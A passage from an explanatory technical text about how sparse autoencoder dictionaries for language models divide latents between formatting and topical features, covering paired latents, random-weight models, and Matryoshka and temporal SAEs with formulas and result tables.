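Even when a signal belongs to the model, the dictionary may use more latents than necessary to represent it. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. They gave each latent i a score:

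```
sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [ cos(encoderᵢ, encoderⱼ) × cos(decoderᵢ, decoderⱼ) ]
```

If a latent's encoder and decoder directions have cosines of −0.97 and −0.98 with those of another latent, the score is 0.95. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers checked and found none. Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in Gemma and GPT-2, and with TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

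Formatting probably takes so many latents because a latent's activation can't be negative. If the model uses one direction for position in a sentence, with positive values near the start and negative values near the end, the SAE needs one latent for each half. This split comes from the SAE's design rather than from the model.

This doubling can explain very little of the formatting share. The layer 25 dictionary has about 105 dense latents, so even if all were paired, only about 50 would be surplus, or 0.3% of the dictionary. Pairs also add little to the number of latents active at a token, because two latents with opposite encoders are rarely active together.

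### Dictionaries for untrained models

Another way to test how much comes from the model is to compare trained models with untrained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained token embeddings, and others had random embeddings too. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so even two newlines had unrelated vectors.

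A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 latents per dictionary. To test each label, the model was given texts with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether these were the tokens that activated the latent. In the larger models, labels for the random versions scored about as well as those for the trained version, but in the smallest models, labels for the trained version scored higher. Labels for the control scored close to chance.

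It may seem odd that a random model has interpretable latents at all, but part of the explanation is simple. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists the few features that are present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

```
Wx = (WD) z
```

The features are still present, and only their directions have changed. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may strengthen it. Because every newline also enters the model as the same vector, an SAE can learn a newline latent from a random model.

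The latents did differ in how many tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

```
H = −Σₜ qₜ ln qₜ
```

where qₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. A latent that is active only on one newline token has an entropy of 0. A recipe latent that is equally active on 50 different tokens has an entropy of ln 50, or about 3.9. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise with depth.

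So the simplest marker latents don't require the model to learn anything. Some of the formatting in a dictionary probably reflects how often tokens appear in the text, as the frequency argument predicts. Latents that combine several tokens, such as the GPT-2 unit that identifies a semicolon after a surname and a year, are harder to attribute to the input alone.

A trained model may still use its newline latents, because a direction can be present from the start and become useful later. Heap and colleagues didn't sort the latents into formatting and other subjects. Applying one formatting classifier to dictionaries for a trained and a random version of the same model would estimate how much of formatting's share exists without learning. If formatting took up 25% of the latents in the random version and 30% in the trained one, most of the trained model's share could come from the text and the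 SAE.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

If ordinary training produces too many narrow latents, a different training method should produce fewer. Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to reduce splitting and absorption. Their dictionary of 65,536 latents contains smaller ones, made up of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. Each of these has to rebuild the activations by itself, and the loss is the sum of the five errors:

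```
L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²
```

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. If newline latent 100 were inactive after colons because latent 40,000 covered those cases, the four smaller dictionaries would all make errors there. The general latent therefore has a reason to stay active.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on the first letters of words, which are a surface property, like most markers. They compared Matryoshka SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active latents per token over a batch. Both averaged 40 active latents per token.

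| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The ordinary dictionary thus used three latents for a feature that one could represent, which slightly improved reconstruction. If every formatting feature split into three latents and other features didn't split, merging the split latents would reduce a formatting share of 30% to 12.5%, since 30 of every 100 latents would become 10 of 80. Other features do split, so the real reduction would be smaller.

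Bussmann and colleagues didn't count surface and topical latents, and there are signs that Matryoshka dictionaries still contain many surface latents. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) searched the labels of a public Matryoshka dictionary with more than 32,000 latents and list nearly 60 that respond to the word "the". That is about 0.2% of the dictionary, which is a lot for one word. General latents near the start of a Matryoshka dictionary don't prevent later ones from dividing common tokens very finely.

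The smallest inner dictionaries are also narrow, which makes hedging worse. Chanin and colleagues tried giving them less weight in the loss. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents with five levels, several measures were best when each level had about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. The researchers don't expect any single setting to remove both absorption and hedging.

### Temporal dictionaries

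Bhalla and colleagues changed the training method to get more topical latents. They reasoned that the subject of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next, while grammar and markup change quickly. In their temporal SAE, a high-level group containing 20% of the latents is trained to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens, while the other 80% are free to change.

For each token in a batch, training compares the high-level activations z with those at the previous token of the same text and at tokens from other texts:

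```
loss for text i = −ln [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ]
```

Here s is cosine similarity and the prime marks the previous token. The full loss also includes the same comparison in the other direction. With two texts, this part of the loss is 0.37 if the similarity is 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts, and 0.69 if both similarities are 0.5. Without the comparison with other texts, latents that never changed would be a perfect solution.

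The researchers trained these dictionaries with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They then trained probes to identify the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Probes on temporal SAEs were clearly better than those on Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs at the first two tasks, and almost as good at the third. In Gemma, the temporal and Matryoshka dictionaries each explained 75% of the variance, and BatchTopK explained 76%.

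This is good evidence that ordinary training affects the balance. The model's activations contain topical information that ordinary dictionaries represent poorly, and a dictionary can represent it better while reconstructing the activations almost as well. So the mixture of latents in an ordinary dictionary is only one of several that fit the activations about equally well.

Variations on the method changed the balance again. The table compares each variation with the standard temporal SAE on the accuracy of probes that used five latents in Pythia-160M.

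| Variation | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with other texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 50% high-level latents | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10% high-level latents | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Random earlier token instead of the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |

With half of the latents in the high-level group, probes identified the source question more accurately and the part of speech less accurately. Bhalla and colleagues chose the size of the group in advance, so the 20% doesn't measure how many topical latents the model needs. Probe accuracy shows how well a few latents represent a property, not how many latents represent it. Part of speech is also grammar rather than layout, and the researchers didn't count formatting latents before and after the change.

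Temporal SAEs still have surface latents. When Bhalla and colleagues used one to compare preferred and rejected answers in HH-RLHF, one of the 15 latents that differed most was labeled "the word the". Temporal SAEs also don't seem to split features less than Matryoshka SAEs do. Bhalla and colleagues claim fewer split features, but their table gives an average of 2.19 for temporal SAEs and 1.96 for Matryoshka SAEs, a small difference given how much the numbers vary.

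The two groups could still help sort formatting features. A latent that is active only on list dashes changes abruptly between tokens, so it should end up in the low-level group. A recipe latent can stay active throughout a document, so it belongs in the high-level group. The group for position latents is harder to predict because they may change gradually along a line and then jump at the next one.

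In one example from Bhalla and colleagues, the activations of the most active latents rose and fell with each answer option of a multiple-choice biology question. The latents could be responding to the option letters, the line breaks or the change in content between options. Rewriting the options as a single sentence without letters or line breaks would show whether the pattern depends on the layout.
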